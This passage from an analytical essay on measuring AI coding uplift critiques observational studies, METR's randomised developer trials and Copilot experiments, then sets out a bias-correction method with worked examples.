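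He and colleagues conclude that AI's total effect lies between about 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. Neither limit is firm, because the lower one depends on the standard regression and the upper one assumes that output without AI would have stayed at its early-2025 level.

The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on tool spending and many new repositories (separate stores of code). In the baseline model, adoption raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so their age may not explain the difference. Managers' output rose by 86 per cent, compared with 27 to 42 per cent for other staff, but many managers had written little code before, so their large percentage gains added little to the firm's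 total output.

### Three model releases and 36 developers

During the study, Anthropic released three models that He and colleagues expected to matter: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The logs don't record which model anyone used, so the researchers tested whether AI users gained more than non-users in the months after each release.

| Release | Extra gain for AI users (log points) | p-value |
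|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.162 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5 | −0.007 | Not significant |
| Opus 4.6 | −0.253 | 0.16 |
| Placebo, August 2025 | 0.093 | 0.20 |

The estimated effect of Opus 4.6, the last real release, was to make AI users about 22 per cent less productive relative to everyone else, but the p-value implies an interval from roughly 45 per cent less to 11 per cent more. The interval is wide because only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use after the release, with 61 such months in total. Some of these developers may have been regular users having a quiet month. The placebo, a month with no release, produced an estimated effect more than half as large as Sonnet 4.5's.

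The test therefore can't distinguish a worthless upgrade from a very valuable one. Records of who used which model would be of limited help, because developers switched models gradually while also using the tools more each month. Randomising the order in which developers got the upgrade would have answered the question.

### Open-source projects matched on earlier activity

Public code repositories offer thousands of possible comparisons but no usage logs. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. They dated adoption from when a Cursor configuration file first appeared, and matched these projects with 1,380 that never added such a file. They matched on each project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its longer history, so that growing projects would be compared with other growing projects.

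The results depend heavily on the method:

| Outcome | Standard regression | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +17.8% | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| Lines of code added | +82.7% | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +18.5% | +30.3% | −10.5% |
| Code complexity | +26.0% | +41.6% | −3.8% |

Commits rose by 55 per cent in the first month and 14.5 per cent in the second, then returned to normal. The standard regression still produced a significant average gain, which is the error to expect when an effect fades.

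The researchers suggest that developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, grew frustrated and stopped. But people may also add a configuration file when they are about to start a burst of work. If so, a useless tool would show the same spike and decline, because matching on the previous six months can't detect a burst that begins in the month of adoption. Output did stay higher in months when someone edited the Cursor files again, which the researchers take as a sign that continued use preserves the gain. But those are by definition months when someone was working on the project.

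Adopting projects also averaged 1,076 pull requests before adoption, compared with 266 for their matched partners. This difference passes the usual test of balance only because the spread across projects is so wide. Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the estimates measure what Cursor added to common practice in 2024 and 2025.

The rise in warnings and complexity is less certain than the study's title suggests. He, Miller and colleagues point out that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method is noisy when few projects adopt in the same month. But the upper ends of that method's 95 per cent intervals, about +14 per cent for warnings and +20 per cent for complexity, are well below the imputation estimates, so noise doesn't fully explain the difference. The imputation method also adjusted for each month's lines of code and number of contributors, which Cursor may itself have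 changed.

Agarwal and colleagues applied nearly the same design to coding agents, which write whole pull requests by themselves. They split the adopters by whether the project already showed signs of an AI code editor:

| | Agent was the first visible AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting projects | 401 | 117 |
| Matched projects | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
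| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Chance alone would not easily produce the difference between the two results for commits. A project's first AI tool may bring most of the benefit, in which case it would be a mistake to add up the gains from successive tools. But the projects that had used AI editors earlier were far more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) against 68, and established projects may absorb new code more slowly whatever tools they use.

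The definition of adoption inflates both columns. A project counts as an adopter from the month of its first agent-written pull request, so that month always includes some activity. It must also go on to reach at least ten such pull requests, which excludes projects whose activity dwindled soon after they tried an agent. The projects they were paired with did not have to meet a similar requirement. In the projects with earlier AI editors, complexity was already significantly higher two months before they adopted agents, so some of that rise has another cause.

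### The same engineer in different weeks

When almost everyone already has a tool, researchers can still compare weeks of heavy and light use. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot, fitted a separate intercept for each engineer and for each week, and controlled for the hours each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers.

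| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Completed pull requests, relative to no use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

The headline figure of 40.5 per cent applies only to the weeks of heaviest AI use. Even if every estimate in the table were a causal effect, the average gain over all weeks would be about 23 per cent.

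Comparing each engineer with herself removes lasting differences in skill and role. It still assumes that, among weeks when she spends the same hours in her editor, her use of Copilot is unrelated to anything else that affects how many pull requests she completes. This is a strong assumption, because the type of work can affect both. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours in her editor every week. In some weeks she debugs, asks Copilot 30 questions and completes two pull requests. In others she builds new features, asks 200 questions and completes three. Even if Copilot saved her no time, she would complete 50 per cent more pull requests in the weeks she used it heavily.

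Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks, some of which rule out alternative explanations for the link between GitHub Copilot use and output. Use of Microsoft 365 Copilot in programs such as Word and Teams barely predicted pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the link. An engineer's use of GitHub Copilot predicted a difference of only 1 to 2 per cent in her teammates' output, which counts against shared deadlines as the explanation. Last week's use didn't improve the prediction once this week's was known. The link was also strongest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, with an increase of 70 per cent in the weeks of heaviest use, so engineers weren't merely splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

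None of these checks would detect the engineer who alternates between faults and features. Her change of task is hers alone, lasts a week and involves coding, and new features tend to touch many files. One check even suggests such a problem, because engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily. The researchers reasonably read this as evidence that people weren't neglecting reviews to write code. But there is little obvious reason why an assistant for writing code would speed up reviewing, and a rise in both writing and reviewing looks like what happens in a generally productive week.

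Other features of the design could make the estimate too low. If Copilot lets an engineer finish early, the estimate misses that benefit because it holds her hours constant. Engineers may also have used other AI tools in some weeks counted as Copilot-free, including Copilot's command-line version, which the data leave out. It isn't clear which errors are larger, so the 40 per cent estimate is better evidence of a correlation between heavy use and high output than of what would happen if engineers used Copilot more.

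### Sorting developers by how much they later used AI

Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition to Evidence*, studied 300 engineers at the Indian company Tata 1mg, which built its own coding assistant. They compared the 30 heaviest users with the 30 lightest, before and after the assistant arrived in March 2025:

| | Lines shipped, January to March | Lines shipped, May to July | Change |
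|---|---|---|---|
| 30 heaviest users | 168,676 | 272,191 | +61.3% |
| 30 lightest users | 253,332 | 224,282 | −11.4% |

The researchers call the gap of 72.7 percentage points a "robust treatment effect". They calculated it as a difference-in-differences, but it is meaningless as an estimate of uplift because they grouped people by their behavior after the assistant arrived.

Comparing heavy and light users of a tool can show a large effect even when the tool has none. In a hypothetical example, sixty engineers each ship 6,000 lines of code in the three months before they get a new tool. Afterwards, half of them happen to get larger projects and ship 9,000 lines each, while the other half get smaller ones and ship 3,000. The tool helps nobody, but everyone sends it one request for every 30 lines they write, so the engineers with larger projects become the heavy users. Their output rises by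 50 per cent while the light users' output falls by 50 per cent, so comparing the two groups gives an estimated treatment effect of 100 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues say they matched the groups on earlier output, but the light users had shipped 50 per cent more code than the heavy users. Some of that gap would probably have closed anyway. If all of it had, that would account for 64 per cent of the difference between the two groups' changes in lines. The light users' 11 per cent decline raises the estimate further, because subtracting it assumes that the heavy users' output would have fallen by as much without AI. But people who had moved to work with less coding would both use AI little and ship less code than before.

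The measure also favours heavy users. They accepted nearly 150,000 lines from the assistant, but their total output rose by only about 103,500, so they must have written some 46,000 fewer lines themselves. That may have saved them time, but the extra lines are useful output only if the assistant's lines do as much as the ones they replaced.

Sergeyuk and colleagues also chose their groups by later behaviour, though they say they don't isolate causal effects. In their logs, the number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month for AI users and by 75 for non-users. To qualify, users had to open JetBrains' AI assistant in every month from April to October 2024, which alone would tend to make their activity rise towards the end of the study. Non-users needed only some activity in October 2022 and October 2024, and could have been idle for most of the time between.

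A defensible version of these studies would group developers by something decided beforehand, such as who had access or which team got the tool first.

### What a count of pull requests leaves out

When a company makes pull requests its target, developers have a reason to split their work into more of them. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. At April 2026 usage, new features had grown by a factor of 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. The evidence is weaker under the stricter comparison with month intercepts, in which adoption raised the number of pull requests by about 15 per cent and lines changed by a statistically insignificant 6 per cent. Longer pull requests may also just contain wordier code, since the number of files in each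 one did not grow.

The extra code also roughly doubled the load on each reviewer, because the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that got a substantive human review took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That cutoff rose to 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 in 2026. The company kept pace mainly by sending less work through substantive human review.

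Whether this is a drawback depends on how good the automated reviews were, which the study didn't measure. If they catch as much as people did, the attention saved is a further gain that isn't reflected in pull request counts, but if they catch less, later maintenance will offset some of the company's gain in speed. In open-source projects, the burden of reviewing falls unevenly. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* found that the most active quarter of contributors reviewed code in about 5 per cent more repositories after GitHub Copilot's launch, with no detectable change among the rest.

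The company's available measures of quality held steady. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which points more to a busy author than to a defective change. These measures would show a sudden collapse in quality, but not faults that surface a year later, outages, or code that colleagues find hard to change. He and colleagues also had no records of customer incidents or of what the added features achieved.

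The count also omits spending. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, not including review time.

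## Coding trials and developers who will not work without AI

If a coin flip decides when a developer may use AI, her workload and enthusiasm no longer affect which tasks get it. That removes the main weakness of the coding studies above. But she still chooses whether to join the trial and which tasks to submit. If she dislikes working without AI, she may decline to join or withhold the tasks where it helps most. The trial's estimate can then be sound for the tasks it includes but miss much of AI's benefit on the work left out.

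### A coin flip for each task

METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers listed real bugs and features from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They described each task and forecast how long it would take, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, splitting the same work into more pieces when using AI could not inflate the result, as it can when a study counts pull requests.

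Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of 2 to 39 per cent. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. The result is an intention-to-treat effect for each task, since developers were free to ignore the tools. In a sample of screen recordings, they used no AI in 16 per cent of the tasks where it was allowed.

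Developers in METR's trial mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it found reflects the tools of early 2025. Even then, METR listed recruitment as a possible source of error, because developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part. The problem was probably small, since few people depended on coding agents at the time and METR paid $150 an hour.

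### The second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and younger projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports the two groups separately:

| | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
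| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so its data alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR nevertheless thinks that developers had probably become faster with AI than they were in early 2025, partly because of what participants said in interviews. It calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because too many developers and tasks were missing. (For the same reason, the two trials make a poor trend line.)

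### How the sample leaked

| Leak | Likely error in the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers decline to join because half their tasks would be without AI | Too low for developers in general |
| Participants withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI | Too low for participants' work as a whole |
| Participants abandon tasks after the coin flip rules out AI | Probably too low, even for the submitted tasks |
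| Pay falls from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too low, because it worsens the first two leaks |
| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Too low if they record the whole wait, too high if they leave out time spent supervising |

The first two kinds of selection happen before tasks are randomised, so they change which developers and tasks the average describes but keep the comparison between tasks with and without AI fair. Abandoned tasks are more damaging because they undo the randomisation. Suppose AI has no effect on speed, and each group has ten tasks that developers expect to take two hours each. In each group, half the tasks turn out to take one hour and half take three. If developers give up on two of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining eight average 1.75 hours, compared with 2 hours for the ten with AI. AI then appears to make tasks take 14 per cent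 longer. Adjusting for the forecasts wouldn't help, because every forecast was two hours. In METR's trial, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Running agents in parallel causes measurement error rather than selection bias. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on it herself and works on something else for the 40 minutes that the agent runs. If she records an hour, AI seems to have slowed her down by 20 per cent, when it saved her 30 minutes.

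The pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare, because willingness to work without AI depends on both the tools and the pay. METR believes the extra selection came mainly from higher expectations of AI and partly from lower pay. The developers who declined and the tasks they withheld seem to have been a minority, which limits the error. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, who matter a lot for forecasting its effects.

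### What the withheld tasks could add

In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had withheld some tasks. The share of work missing could be much smaller. If 40 per cent of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only a tenth of the total would be missing.

Let w be the withheld share of the work, measured by how long it would take without AI. The saving on all the work is then

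overall saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

Take the 4 per cent saving for new developers, and suppose that the withheld tasks are a fifth of their work and would take 50 per cent less time with AI. The overall saving is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50, or about 13 per cent. Only the 4 per cent comes from the trial. The fifth and the 50 per cent are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on both:

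| Withheld share of the work | Withheld tasks save 12% | Save 50% | Save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% | 21% |
| 40% | 7% | 22% | 38% |

The 90 per cent column has some basis in what participants told METR. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The 12 per cent comes from *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data. It found an average saving of 6 per cent across the whole sample, and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour.

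That modest figure is a reason to doubt the larger corrections. Developers withhold tasks on which they expect AI to save a lot of time, but in the first trial they expected a speedup and AI slowed them down. Still, the tasks on which AI would save the most time may be the ones they withheld, so we can't tell from the submitted tasks what the withheld ones would have shown.

If a fifth of the work is missing, the overall saving can't exceed 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100, or 23 per cent, because AI can't save more than all the time on a task. The saving is at least 4 per cent if the withheld tasks benefit at least as much as the others. Both limits treat the 4 per cent figure as exact. Across the interval around that figure, the central estimate of 13 per cent ranges from 3 to 22 per cent.

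TFD also tried a rough correction and got 20 per cent. The correction assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest estimated savings in the sample. The post presents this as an exploration and deliberately uses values that favour a large speed-up. If the figure of half for missing tasks rests on METR's survey, it is very high, for the reason given above.

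The formula also applies to developers who decline to participate. If they do a quarter of all the work and would save 30 per cent, an overall saving of 13 per cent for participants becomes about 17 per cent for everyone. Here too, nobody has measured the decliners' share of the work or how much they would save.

### Which tasks count as the work

The overall saving depends on how "a fifth of the work" is measured. If the withheld tasks take up a fifth of the hours developers spend with AI, they would take up about a third of the hours needed without it, and the overall saving rises from 13 to 19 per cent.

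A note by METR (2026) explains why changes in task choice matter. In its example, an engineer spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time each pull request takes, and she still splits her day evenly, so she now writes eight. Her old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 33 per cent. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50 per cent. If she chooses her tasks well, the uplift in the value of her work is between the two.

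The gap becomes much wider when some tasks take very little time with AI. A developer might withhold an elaborate dashboard that takes an hour with AI and three days without it. If she would never have built it by hand, counting it as three days saved greatly exaggerates what she gained. Adding back withheld tasks therefore brings the estimate closer to the time AI saves on the tasks developers do now, which can be much greater than the increase in the value of their work.

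### Three companies, before most developers had the tool

Trials are easier to run before people depend on a tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials of an early GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as developers typed. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Among 4,867 developers, those who used the tool because they were offered it completed 26.08 per cent more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent.

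The companies ran the trials as part of their ordinary business, and Microsoft's control group received no messages about the study, so few people had a chance to stay out of the trial because of what they expected from AI. Developers who were offered Copilot could still ignore it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of them signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5 per cent only after two reminders the following February. Across the three companies, 30 to 40 per cent of developers never tried it.

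Low take-up makes the estimates noisy, because the effect on users is calculated by dividing the effect of access by the difference in take-up. When only 8.5 per cent of one group use the tool, a chance difference of 1 per cent in output becomes an apparent effect of 12 per cent. Cui and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to weeks with a larger difference in take-up.

But the gap in access didn't last. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. The manufacturer randomised invitation dates, and everyone had access within six weeks.

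Cui and colleagues also report what a standard difference-in-differences regression gives for the same companies:

| Change in pull requests (standard error) | Using random access | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% (12.9) | +7.6% (2.5) |
| Accenture | +17.9% (18.7) | +52.7% (9.5) |
| Manufacturer | +54.0% (42.6) | +1.7% (2.5) |
| Combined | +26.1% (10.3) | +6.2% (1.7) |

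The observational estimates are far more precise than the trial estimates, but they are much lower at two companies and much higher at the third. Selection may explain some of these differences, and its direction may have differed between companies. The regression also averages over different people and months, and it can compare later adopters with existing users. Noise cannot be ruled out either, since the combined estimates differ by slightly less than two standard errors. The table does not support applying a standard discount for selection to all observational studies.

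The 26 per cent estimate applies only to developers who adopted the tool because they were offered it. At Microsoft, newer employees were more likely to adopt Copilot than longer-serving ones (82 compared with 72 per cent by the end of the data), and less experienced developers gained more. Applying 26 per cent to a whole workforce could therefore overstate the gain. The gain is smaller still for a firm that only offers the tool. At Microsoft's take-up rate after the reminders, a 27 per cent gain among users averages out to about 11 or 12 per cent across everyone offered it.

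Whole trials can be left out of a headline figure too. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs hit 42 per cent of its participants, leaving no data on who used Copilot. With conservative guesses about use, its estimated effect was a fall of 39 per cent, with a standard error of 37. Including this experiment lowers the combined gain from 26 to 21 per cent. Cui and colleagues had good reason to leave out such poor data, but the change shows how uncertain the 26 per cent is.

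### Redesigning the trial

METR has considered shorter, better-paid experiments, which should make developers more willing to follow the rules. It has also considered randomising developers instead of tasks. Developers would then have less opportunity to choose tasks strategically, but anyone who joined would risk losing AI for all their tasks, so even more heavy users might decline. A trial could also rule out AI for one task in ten instead of one in two. Developers would give up less by taking part, but the trial would need nearly three times as many tasks for the same precision.

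Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they have selection problems too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. The response rate among people METR emailed was only about 2 per cent, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could check public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

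A researcher can also estimate uplift from output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model implies an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa prefers a figure of around 2.5, to allow for wordier and less useful code.

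This avoids selection into a trial, but it has no comparison group, so it attributes the entire eightfold rise in code output to AI. If other changes alone would have doubled output, AI's share would be a factor of four, and the same model would give an uplift of 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment estimates that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. These figures describe the company's overall progress, so they can't be compared directly with time saved per task.

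METR's newest design still randomises but lets everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, and because everyone was set the same task, participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI best.

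The pilot measures the gain from one model to the next. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as working without AI on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but measuring the speedup from Opus 4.6 would again require people to work without AI. A script with a measurable running time may also suit AI better than most research, where much of the work is deciding what to try.

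## Correcting an estimate before it enters a forecast

No trial covers every worker, task and model that a forecast concerns, so forecasters often have to rely on field estimates that may be biased. They can still use such an estimate if they subtract the bias they expect and widen the range to allow for the bias they can't predict. Medical statisticians have worked out ways to do this, because health agencies sometimes have to decide on a treatment when most of the evidence comes from flawed studies. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, set out a method that suits AI with little change:

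1. State the effect the forecast needs, including the people, the tasks, the model and what people would use otherwise.
2. Describe an ideal version of the study, with the same people, tool and outcome but no selection, missing data or measurement error.
3. List how the real study differs from the ideal one. Give each difference a likely sign and size, then shift the estimate and widen its range.
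4. List how the ideal study differs from the forecast, and adjust for that as well.

In the customer-support study, managers may have picked agents who were improving anyway. An ideal study of the same assistant would remove that error, but it would still describe a tool from 2020. Turner and colleagues call the first kind of problem an internal bias and the second an external bias. Whoever estimates the size of these biases should ignore the study's result, or they will correct a surprising estimate more than an expected one.

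### Putting a number on each bias

To size an internal bias, Turner and colleagues ask what apparent effect it would produce if the treatment did nothing. Each assessor marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. The middle of the range is the expected bias, and half its width is roughly one standard deviation. This table does the same, in log points, for an invented study of developers who signed up for an AI tool:

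| Source of bias | Range | Expected bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people signed up after weak months | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Some changed projects or habits in the same month | −0.04 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Part of the adopters' earlier lead would have faded | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Colleagues' AI use changed non-adopters' output | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
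| Total | | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The expected biases add up. If the four errors are independent, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If the errors in the first two rows had a correlation of 0.5, the total standard deviation would be 0.11.

Data can inform some of these ranges. Ghanem and colleagues' formula for fading gaps gives −0.03 if adopters started 0.30 log points ahead and would have lost a tenth of that lead without adopting. Data from before adoption can't show whether people changed projects when they adopted, so that row has the widest range. Turner and colleagues suggest asking four or five people to estimate the ranges. In their experience, each study took a person about an hour, plus at least an hour of preparation.

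These figures are rough, but without them readers still have to judge the bias themselves. Greenland (2005) points out in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data* that they have to do this informally, and often do it badly when the standard errors are small.

Some flaws scale the estimated effect up or down instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose a tenth of the comparison group secretly uses the tool and gains as much as the adopters. The study then measures only nine tenths of the effect, so the forecaster should subtract the other biases first and then divide by 0.9. A simple way to recognise this kind of flaw is to check that it would cause no error if the tool had no effect.

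### The corrected estimate

Suppose the study estimated a gain of 0.20 log points with a standard error of 0.06, and the biases are those in the table.

corrected estimate = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

corrected standard error = √(0.06² + 0.10²) = 0.117

95 per cent range = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.117 = −0.08 to 0.38

The range before correction was 0.08 to 0.32. The corrected gain converts to 16 per cent, with a range from an 8 per cent loss to a 46 per cent gain.

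A forecast should use the whole distribution rather than zero, even though the new range includes zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that the tool raised output, and a two-thirds chance that it raised it by at least 0.10.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bias. A study with four times as many people would halve the standard error to 0.03, but the range would still be −0.05 to 0.35. Halving the standard deviation of the bias instead, perhaps by finding out what else changed when people signed up, would narrow the range to about 0.00 to 0.30.

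A correction like this does not always overturn a result. Turner and colleagues applied theirs to eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing harmful antibodies. The variance of the combined estimate almost tripled, but the effect was so large that strong evidence for it remained.

### How biased observational studies have been

Forecasters can check their guesses against cases where researchers have both a trial and an observational estimate of the same effect. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took a trial of the job training programme discussed earlier and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. The trial showed a gain of $886 a year for men, while the standard methods of the time often gave large losses. Later work, reviewed in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), came much closer to the trial's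 result by comparing trainees only with similar people.

Imbens and Xu also reanalysed the data with a range of modern methods. Once the groups were comparable, the methods largely agreed, but placebo tests on earnings from before the programme still suggested bias. Agreement among methods doesn't rule out bias, because they may share a false assumption.

Measuring how much bias varies requires such comparisons from many programmes. In healthcare, Cochrane's *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials* reports that trials and observational studies differ only very slightly on average. But large errors in opposite directions could still average out to a small difference.

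In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) found this across 44 trials of development programmes. With their best method, the average bias was −0.047 standard deviations of the outcome, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the spread of the bias across programmes was 0.161. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the trial's result only 70 per cent of the time. Allowing for bias, using the calculation above plus a term for uncertainty about the average bias, raised this to 94 per cent. By these figures, a trial of 148 people who all follow their assignment is as precise as an observational study of unlimited size.

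Those observational estimates compared people at a single point in time. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between groups, so its errors may well be smaller. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (Zurovac, Cook and colleagues, 2021) analysed 39 comparisons, mostly from education and job training. Bias was smallest and least variable in studies that measured the outcome beforehand, drew the comparison group from the same place and adjusted for many other characteristics. A good study within one firm can do all three. In the paper's more cautious analysis, the chance that bias is within 0.10 standard deviations is 59 to 83 per cent, depending on how the results are grouped.

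If the bias averages zero and follows a normal distribution, those chances imply a spread of 0.07 to 0.12 standard deviations. Where log output has a standard deviation of 0.8 across workers, that spread equals 0.06 to 0.10 log points, and the figure from Bernard and colleagues converts to 0.13 log points. The 0.10 in the worked example is therefore realistic, though people may not adopt AI tools for the same reasons they enter training programmes. The three GitHub Copilot trials are too few and too noisy to give a better figure.

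### Ten studies with the same bias

Suppose ten studies each estimate 0.20 with a standard error of 0.06, and each has an expected bias of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The corrected average is 0.15, but its range depends on how much of the bias the studies share:

| Share of the bias variance common to all ten studies | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Half | 0.00 to 0.30 |
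| All | −0.05 to 0.35 |

Ten studies with the same bias barely narrow the range of −0.08 to 0.38 that a single study gave, and a hundred would do little better. Averaging removes noise because random errors cancel. But if developers everywhere tend to start using AI when a big project begins, every estimate is too high for the same reason, and so is the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that biases are probably correlated across studies and that their method ignores this, so the studies should get even less weight than the method gives them.

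*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the extreme case of this, in which a researcher knows nothing about the average bias. Observational studies then add nothing to what a trial has already shown, however many there are. An average estimate of 0.20 fits a true effect of 0.20 with no bias just as well as no effect with a bias of 0.20.

Estimating the average bias from the same studies makes the problem worse, because it narrows the calculated range without moving the estimate from the trial's value. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with a large water-saving experiment whose full result was −0.48. A small part of the experiment gave −1.40, with a range of −4.89 to 2.08. Adding observational data in this way left the estimate at −1.40 but narrowed the range to −1.84 to −0.97, which excludes the full result.

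The researchers' remedy is to run the same kind of study on something known to have no effect, so that any apparent effect must be bias. This brought the water estimate to −0.58, with a range from −0.90 to −0.27. The test was favourable because they had built the fake treatment to have the same selection as the real one. A software firm could try this with an optional colour scheme for its code editor. If developers who switch to it seem to become 5 per cent more productive, some of the apparent gain from AI is probably selection too. But the test would miss the bias from developers who try an AI tool because they have a big new project, since that is hardly a reason to change colours.

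The correction also matters when a forecaster combines a field study with a trial. Suppose the trial gives 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. If the forecaster weights each result by its precision, the uncorrected field study gets 74 per cent of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.17. After correction, the field study gets 42 per cent and the combined estimate is 0.12. Pooling the individual records instead lets the larger dataset and its biases dominate, according to *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021).

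### Customer support, medicine and coding compared

The table applies the third step to the main field study in each area. These studies cover support agents at the American software company, AI scribes at five medical centres, and developers at the company with the doubling target.

| | Customer support | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Managers | Mostly the clinicians | The developers |
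| What counted as adoption | Access, after training | Access | First recorded use |
| Length of follow-up | Under a year | At most about two years | Nine months in the event study |
| Estimate | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 10% less time on notes | 14 to 22% more pull requests |
| What could make it too high | People without the tool left more often, and output may dip before they go | Clinicians may sign up when paperwork is heavy | Developers may change their work or habits in the same month |
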